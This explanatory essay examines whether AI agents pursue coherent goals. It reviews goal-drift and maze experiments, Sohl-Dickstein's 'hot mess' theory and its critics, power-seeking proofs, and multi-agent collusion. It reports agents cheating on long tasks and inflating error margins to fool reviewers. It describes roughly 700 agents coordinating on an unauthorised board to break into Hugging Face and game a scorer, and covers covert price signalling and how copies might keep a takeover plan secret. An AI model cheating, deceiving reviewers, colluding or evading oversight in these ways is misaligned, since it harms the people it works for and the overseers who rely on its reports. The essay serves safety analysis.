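An agent may gradually abandon its assigned goal for another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this "goal drift" by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news reports and emails favouring the other goal, such as a complaint about poor returns from someone with a stake in the fund. Nobody directly ordered it to change its goal.

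An agent's drift score is the drop in the share of available money it invests according to its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share drops from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply in both cases when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

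Some of the drift under the weaker instructions may have been good judgement. If investors sent a human fund manager many emails worrying about emissions, the manager could reasonably conclude that they wanted something besides profit. The stronger instructions rule out that reading, so they better test whether an agent can hold a goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit first so that it could reduce emissions later, and had to recognise when it had made enough and switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments against its goal after switching in any of 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents failed to sell their old, polluting shares more often than they bought new ones.

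To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single meaningless token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier messages with random text, agents failed more often as the number of these messages grew. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their own history, though the evidence is tentative because most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

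Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, all from 2024 or 2025. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, held its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps under pressure. But several did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the assigned goal. Others seemed to identify the right goal but didn't fully return to it. For instance, some invested new money correctly but kept the wrong shares. In the longest version of the goal-switching test, only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

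In another test, they gave an agent the goal of profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning stage kept seeking profit. With its reasoning stage switched on, Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the new goal, so without it the model was probably continuing its earlier pattern of trades rather than protecting its goal, as Bostrom predicts agents will. An agent can pursue one goal steadily because of the record of its earlier steps, and pursue a different one in a new conversation.

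These experiments show that models have clearly become better at holding an assigned goal, at least in a simple simulation. Training that rewards finishing long tasks would encourage this. The results also suggest that an agent's goal can depend on the record it inherits, which matters when agents work from one another's notes.

### Looking for a goal inside the model

An agent's internal activity might reveal whether it is pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern when its behaviour doesn't. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and internal activity in GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave the model a maze written as text, and it had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

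The model chose well in small, open mazes and less well in large, crowded ones. Rotating a maze or swapping its start and finish made no significant difference, so it wasn't just favouring a direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

Then the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally good routes, one of which had a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4 against 75.5 percent). With about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

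Thorstad's chest-opening agent had learned to collect keys while training in a game. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model they tested may have associated keys with progress because its training text described games in which keys matter. In both cases, training produced an attraction to keys that nobody had put in the instructions. The model's attraction was weak, since the model ignored the key in most runs when there was no door.

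The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 75 percent of squares correctly before the model began reasoning, and usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were wrong for the real maze, 57.9 percent were right for the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

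The model's moves fitted the real maze better overall than the reconstructed one, which weakens this evidence. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to choose a single square for the goal, and the reconstruction fitted better when they allowed several. They also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. Altering a single layer of the network had no effect, so the information that the probes read may not be what guides the model.

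Other probes predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before it had finished reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The model therefore seems to have some plan beyond its next move, but only to reach a square that the researchers chose. Nothing in these results suggests that it has a goal that would persist after the maze.

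### Aims that nobody assigned

METR's tasks, the towers, the investment fund and the mazes all give an agent a goal and measure how well it pursues that goal, so they can't show that an agent has the same goal of its own in every task. Arike and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention earlier work in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values although nobody had told them to. That is better evidence of lasting values, because the task didn't give the models the aim of keeping them, but it doesn't show that those values amount to one goal.

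Evaluators were still working out how to study this in 2026. Time horizons measure only what AI systems are able to do. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) said it was exploring ways to assess whether AI systems might take catastrophic actions in practice.

According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-written summary of METR's later report on risks from advanced AI, at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. About 25 of the 44 incidents that METR analysed involved deception. In one case, an agent reported a wider margin of error so that a cheated result would look plausible to a human reviewer. These figures are second-hand and need checking against the original.

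If they are right, they show an unintended tendency that recurs across tasks. The summary attributes this to reinforcement learning that rewards results rather than honest work. This could happen in at least two ways. Training might give an agent a lasting desire for high scores, or it might teach the agent many separate tricks for getting past difficult tests, just as a pupil may copy answers in French and physics without caring about marks in general. An agent that wanted high scores for their own sake should sometimes accept a worse result today to get better ones later. We can't learn whether agents would do this by counting how often they cheat.

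### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

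Summarising the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept the cheated results. Because they pursued an aim for so long and divided the work between them, the incident is strong evidence that AI agents can be coherent in two of the senses people use, staying on a long task and having parts that work together.

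It is weaker evidence of a single fixed goal, because the agents were all taking the same test rather than doing unrelated jobs, so they already had a common interest in its score. Roughly 500 of the agents using the board also didn't join the attack, and at least one declined because it considered the activity malicious. Copies of a single-minded optimiser that shared one goal should have been more united, unless some judged that they could help more by staying out.

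The idea that the agents were pursuing a score, which training had taught them to value, explains more of what happened. An agent trained mainly on test results has a reason to look for whatever decides those results. This would also explain why the agents kept going even after they had found a way to cheat, since a cheated answer earns nothing if the scorer rejects it. If this explanation is right, the agents might behave well on work without a score, or they might look for a score there too.

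The agents may also have become fixated on the scorer during this test. An agent that joined the board on the third day would have found thousands of messages from others treating the scorer as the problem to solve. Newcomers may have adopted that aim from the messages, as agents did in the experiments by Menon and colleagues, but on a much larger scale. If so, the aim lasted partly because new agents could read about it, and most of the agents might never have pursued it if they had worked alone.

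These last two explanations could both be true. Training could have made the agents inclined to satisfy the scorer, and the board could have turned scattered attempts to cheat into one project. That seems more likely than a goal the agents carried into every task, because it explains both the target they chose and how the effort spread. A lasting goal would be much more plausible if the same models were found to seek information about scoring during unrelated work, or to save what they had learned for later jobs.

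The agents' records are imperfect evidence of their motives. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of the report by the company noze, mentions that 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents more thoroughly, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

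## How much danger depends on single-mindedness

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though about 500 of the agents using the unauthorised board stayed out of it. A group of agents can therefore do damage without all wanting the same thing. It is harder to say whether such a group, or a single agent with muddled aims, could take over the world, and some researchers doubt that it could.

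### Industrial accidents instead of takeover

In his 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein distinguished AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal, which could threaten humanity's existence, from AI that pursues no consistent goal, which would pose risks more like industrial accidents or misinformation. He thought the second kind of misalignment more likely in practice. Hägele and colleagues came to a similar view in 2026, suggesting a future in which AI sometimes causes industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down.

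Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* warns that this claim is about to enter discussions about governance, and calls for closer scrutiny of it. The claim could well affect policy, because a government that expects accidents will probably want inspections and emergency shut-offs, as it does for chemical plants, while one that expects a takeover will also want to know what AI systems are trying to achieve.

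The claim combines a prediction about how AI will fail with a judgement about how bad those failures will be. The judgement needs its own support, because accidents aren't always small. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Hägele and colleagues point out that the risks from failure grow as we give AI broader tasks. A lapse of attention that is harmless in an AI that recommends poems could be disastrous in one that runs a reactor.

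### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that a more intelligent agent could be less coherent and still achieve more. He suggests that, roughly,

$$\text{effective capability} = \text{total capability} \times \text{fraction applied coherently}.$$

Suppose a simple agent has a capability of 10 and applies 90 percent of it coherently, while an advanced one has a capability of 1,000 and applies only 20 percent coherently. The simple agent's effective capability is 9 and the advanced agent's is 200. The advanced agent is much less coherent, but it gets about 22 times as much done. Effective capability rises whenever capability grows by a larger factor than coherence shrinks, so a fall in coherence isn't reassuring until we know how fast capability is growing.

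Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers can and should settle this by measuring effective capability. METR's time horizons come fairly close to measuring it, since an agent gets no credit for abilities it fails to apply.

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the LessWrong discussion of his post, a commenter claims that the classic arguments about AI risk survive his objection if we replace "intelligence" in them with his own product of intelligence and coherence. Developers train AI to do things for them, which rewards intelligence and coherence together rather than intelligence alone. An AI too disorganised to take over the world would also struggle to compete with better-organised ones for customers. This is a good reason to expect effective capability to keep rising, but a weaker reason to expect a takeover, because customers pay for coherence on the jobs they assign.

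The formula is also too simple. It treats the capability that an agent doesn't apply coherently as idle, but some of it may work against the rest. If the advanced agent puts 200 units of effort into a project and 150 into undermining it, the net effort is 50. If it puts 200 into each, it achieves nothing. A commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* compares the parts of an agent to waves, which can cancel out or combine into something larger. Parts that fit together well can achieve more than the sum of what each would achieve alone, so the formula may also underestimate what coherent agents can achieve.

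The danger also depends on how an agent's coherence is spread over time. If a bank's five guards take turns staying awake, one is always on duty. If all five are awake for the same fifth of the night, the average number on duty is the same, but a burglar would much prefer this bank because it is unguarded the rest of the night. Similarly, an AI that applied 20 percent of its ability all the time could carry out a long plan that would be impossible for one that applied all of its ability 20 percent of the time.

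Finally, effective capability measures an agent's progress towards a goal, but people nearby may care more about what the rest of its effort does. A demolition crew that spends four-fifths of its time knocking down the wrong buildings is extremely destructive despite not being very effective.

### Harming something more coherent than oneself

An agent doesn't have to be more coherent than its victim to cause harm, according to the longest reply in the 2023 discussion. This is probably the comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that RobertM later called a sufficient refutation of Sohl-Dickstein's post. The commenter points out that people are much less coherent than amoebas, yet kill them all the time by washing their hands or pouring bleach down a drain. The commenter also reports having broken thermostats that were perfectly coherent about temperature, and adds that the US Congress ranked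 near the bottom of the survey for coherence, but its laws still bind everyone in the discussion.

The commenter rewrites Sohl-Dickstein's argument from an amoeba's point of view: humans are less coherent than amoebas, so amoebas shouldn't expect humans to pursue a goal that harms them. That conclusion is plainly false, and the commenter asks why the same reasoning should work any better for humans facing a superintelligence.

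This is somewhat unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who never claimed that incoherent AI was harmless. But it does show that his argument needs coherence to fall fast enough to cancel the growth in power, and nobody has shown that it does. The commenter adds that we may already allow for an agent's disorganisation when we estimate its power. When we call a company powerful, for example, we usually mean that it gets things done despite its internal quarrels. Lowering the estimate for incoherence would then count the same weakness twice.

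The commenter also warns that powerful agents could become safer on average while the worst accident grew larger, and compares this to insurance. Suppose the cost of each policy typically varies by £1,000, independently of the others. With 100 policies, an insurer's total cost typically varies by £10,000, or £100 per policy. With 10,000 policies, the variation per policy falls to £10, but the total variation rises to £100,000. The larger insurer's costs are steadier relative to its size, but its worst year could cost far more.

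An important weakness of the comparison with amoebas is that amoebas didn't build humans, can't inspect them, and never had a chance to switch them off. People will be able to study and correct AI systems for at least part of their development, so an AI's disorganisation could matter a great deal then, even if it would make no difference once the AI was overwhelmingly powerful.

Another comparison, from a commenter in the 2026 discussion, concerns influence rather than accidents. Agents generally have opinions about what things should be like, and if a much more capable agent lives next to an anthill, the ants' opinions won't count for long. A family might want a patio one year and a vegetable garden the next, and either project would destroy the ants' home, even if the family had no lifelong goal or any feelings about ants.

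This argument seems right about who gets to decide, but it leaves open what happens to the other side. Most anthills survive because nobody has a use for the land. How badly people would fare alongside a superintelligence depends on how much of the world its projects required, and a single-minded maximiser might require all of it. An AI with many modest projects might leave us plenty of room while still ignoring our wishes.

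A third commenter, writing in 2023, would rather ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment. Humans may be a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never exist unless someone tried to make them. On this view, misalignment is dangerous because systems pursue objectives, even if those objectives are complicated or hard to understand. The commenter argues that too much influence kills people if it is directed at an outcome they couldn't choose.

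Influence is useful to monitor because developers can limit some of it directly, for instance by restricting an AI's access to money, machinery or other computers. But the commenter's warning is about influence directed at an outcome, and directing it takes some coherence. To build a helicopter, a person needs to stick to a plan for months, which is far less than a lifetime of single-mindedness. This is why another participant in the discussion says that human levels of coherence would be enough for an AI to kill or confine people.

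### What a planned takeover requires

Some plans need more coherence than others. An AI that intended to seize power but wasn't yet strong enough would have to behave well for months or years, keep its preparations secret, and still want the same thing when its chance came. If it worked through many copies, they would have to agree on the aim and recognise the right moment.

Even a small amount of unreliability can ruin a plan like this. Suppose 100 copies share a secret, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping it for a week. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them keep it for one week is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, and the chance that they all keep it for ten weeks is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000.

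These figures suggest why Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherent AI is less likely to take us by surprise, but they depend on people noticing a single slip and understanding what it means. A company whose agents do many strange things every day could easily dismiss a confession as another oddity. The copies could also reduce their risk of exposure by sharing less information or correcting one another. Copies of the same model also may not fail independently.

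Frequent faults are easy to see in testing, but serious ones can be rare enough to miss. If an agent does something disastrous in one run out of 10,000, a developer who tests it 300 times has a 97 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then run the agent a million times a day, it will cause about 100 disasters daily. The developer would find out quickly, but only after the damage had started.

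People may also give AI power without any AI plotting to get it. If companies and governments let AI make more and more decisions because it makes them well enough, no AI has to hide anything or wait for an opportunity. The AI's aims could change from month to month while its control over the economy kept growing. Taking that control back might become difficult just because nobody remembered how to do the work.

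A deliberate, secret seizure of power therefore depends on stable aims much more than accidents or a gradual loss of control do. The commenter who compared agents to waves adds that a more intelligent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent one if its advantage in intelligence were large enough. Such an agent might prefer to work on its projects rather than make itself more coherent. An advantage that large could make concealment unnecessary for an AI that became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, but an AI that gained power slowly would still have to evade people looking for trouble.

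### Whether power appeals to agents with unknown goals

An agent also needs a reason to want power. To look for such a reason without knowing the agent's goals, Tarsney gives a maximiser a random utility function. At a position $A$, the agent chooses among plans, each of which gives a lottery over a finite set of outcomes. Let $\mathcal{L}(A)$ be the set of these lotteries. Roughly, $A$ gives more power than $B$ if $\mathcal{L}(A)$ is larger than $\mathcal{L}(B)$.

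The random draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any range of utilities, and the agent must almost certainly care about which outcome occurs. Tarsney then proves what such an agent will do under four definitions of "larger":

| $A$ gives more power than $B$ if | A random agent choosing between them is |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}(A)$ contains every lottery in $\mathcal{L}(B)$ and some others | More likely to choose $A$ |
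| $\mathcal{L}(A)$ extends beyond $\mathcal{L}(B)$ in every direction | Almost certain to choose $A$ |
| The first condition holds after we swap outcomes around in $\mathcal{L}(B)$ | At least as likely to choose $A$ |
| The second condition holds after we swap outcomes around in $\mathcal{L}(B)$ | More likely to choose $A$ |

The first result holds because the agent can do anything from $A$ that it could do from $B$, and under some utility functions one of the extra lotteries is better. In the second case, whichever lottery in $\mathcal{L}(B)$ the agent likes best, choosing $A$ lets it shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent will even accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach $A$. Swapping outcomes lets us compare power over different things, but it weakens the prediction, because someone might turn down great influence over a distant city for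 a little influence over their own street.

With some idealisation, these results cover several of the instrumental goals that Bostrom and Omohundro discuss. A destroyed agent is left with only the lottery that follows from doing nothing. An agent that survives could also do nothing, so it keeps that lottery and usually has others. Free information works similarly, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

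Real choices rarely fit these definitions neatly, since most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict what a random agent will choose. His proof compares an agent that is easy to please with one that is hard to please. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. From one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. From the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6. These are the highest expected utilities the two agents can get:

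| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the positions by power predicts both choices, so we have to know something about the agent's goals.

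The prediction that an agent will seek power becomes stronger when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Few maximisers would turn that down unless they already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks we may be able to predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for such control and seeking it is dangerous. Even so, he regards a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power as more than enough to worry about.

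Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's power. Agents that want different things and refuse to defer to one another are more likely to compete for power. He also considers agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, which could refuse to seek it even when it would help them.

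None of this requires a single goal, because a random utility function can combine any number of values. But Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change. An agent whose goals changed every week might still collect computers, since they would help with each week's goals. But it would have less reason to save them for later if it expected its future self to use them for something it didn't care about. Stable aims therefore matter more when an agent has to build up power slowly than when it could gain power and use it straight away.

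### Many agents with one effect

A group can also behave more coherently than any of its members. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that agents may drift into collusion when they interact, even if each does what its developers want. They cite market experiments in which AI agents, without being told to, divided products among themselves or competed less.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two shops each use an AI to set prices every week. If both charge high prices, each shop earns 80. If both charge low prices, each earns 50. If one charges less than the other, the cheaper shop earns 100 and the other earns 20. In a single week, each AI does better by charging a low price, whatever the other does. But suppose both start with high prices and each then copies the other's last price. An AI that instead cuts its price and keeps it low earns 100 in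 the first week and 50 in each week after that, or 550 over ten weeks. If it keeps its price high, it earns 800.

Each AI is doing its assigned job, and an auditor who examined either one alone would find it trying to earn money for its shop. Yet customers face a stable cartel that nobody told the AIs to form. Pierucci and colleagues add that agents might coordinate secretly by hiding signals in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions.

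A price cartel is far less serious than world domination, and a regulator can change the incentives behind it. But the example shows that testing models one at a time can miss coherence that appears only when they work together. Pierucci and colleagues build on work at Google DeepMind by Tomašev and colleagues, who consider a "patchwork" route to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). On that route, general ability comes from many specialised agents working together, though none of them has it alone.

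Sohl-Dickstein suggested that AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models cooperate than to make each model more powerful, because organisations may be more coherent than their members. If he is right, developers could build a fairly coherent system out of incoherent models by having them check one another's work. That would make the system more useful but also remove some of the protection that the models' incoherence was supposed to provide.

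A participant in the 2023 discussion suggests that a single superintelligent system might run many lines of activity at once, some highly coherent and others exploratory. The system as a whole would have no single goal, but people would still have to deal with each of its coherent parts.

### What each view implies for safety work

If most failures will be accidents, developers should limit how much damage one mistake can do. They can keep backups, require approval for irreversible actions, and install shut-offs that work even if the AI running the plant is distracted. One commenter in the 2026 discussion recommends methods based on control theory, which engineers use to keep complex systems within safe limits. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that different kinds of incoherent failure need different remedies.

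Having several AIs check each other's work helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent checkers each miss 10 percent of dangerous errors, all three will miss only one in 1,000. Three copies of one model with the same blind spot may all miss the same one in ten. Extra checkers help even less when the training objective is wrong. For example, customer service agents that learned to close complaints without solving them could approve one another's work.

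This is partly why Hägele and colleagues want relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, which greater capability doesn't fix. Their advice is sound even if one rejects the accidents claim, because an AI that competently pursues the wrong training objective is dangerous either way.

Hägele and colleagues are less concerned with constraining an AI that perfectly optimises a goal nobody trained it to pursue. But their method needs a known right answer, which they acknowledge limits what they can measure about hidden objectives, so tests for hidden aims are still needed. Researchers could give an agent unrelated jobs and look for an outcome it keeps promoting, or check whether it behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Such tests could be worthwhile even if accidents were 50 times as common as attempts to seize power, if the average attempt did more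 than 50 times as much damage as the average accident.

If groups of agents are the main concern, developers also have to watch how agents interact. Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph" that sets out who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review evidence. They want incentives that make following the rules an agent's best option. This could discourage collusion between AIs that run shops, but it would be less reliable against agents powerful enough to avoid the penalties.

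Work on making AI reliable can conflict with work on making its aims safe. Better memory and error correction make an agent less likely to abandon a task halfway through, but they would also help an agent with a harmful aim to keep pursuing it. A developer who makes AI more reliable before checking what it is trying to do may remove the faults that would have revealed a bad plan.

Sohl-Dickstein's own warning sign is intelligence and coherence rising together. This already seems to be happening in two senses of coherence, since newer agents can complete much longer tasks and larger models in several families answer more uniformly across runs. Both changes could simply reflect greater skill at assigned work, so they justify looking harder for hidden aims but aren't evidence that any exist. It would be much more worrying if, as models improved, they increasingly pursued the same unassigned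 outcome in unrelated jobs.
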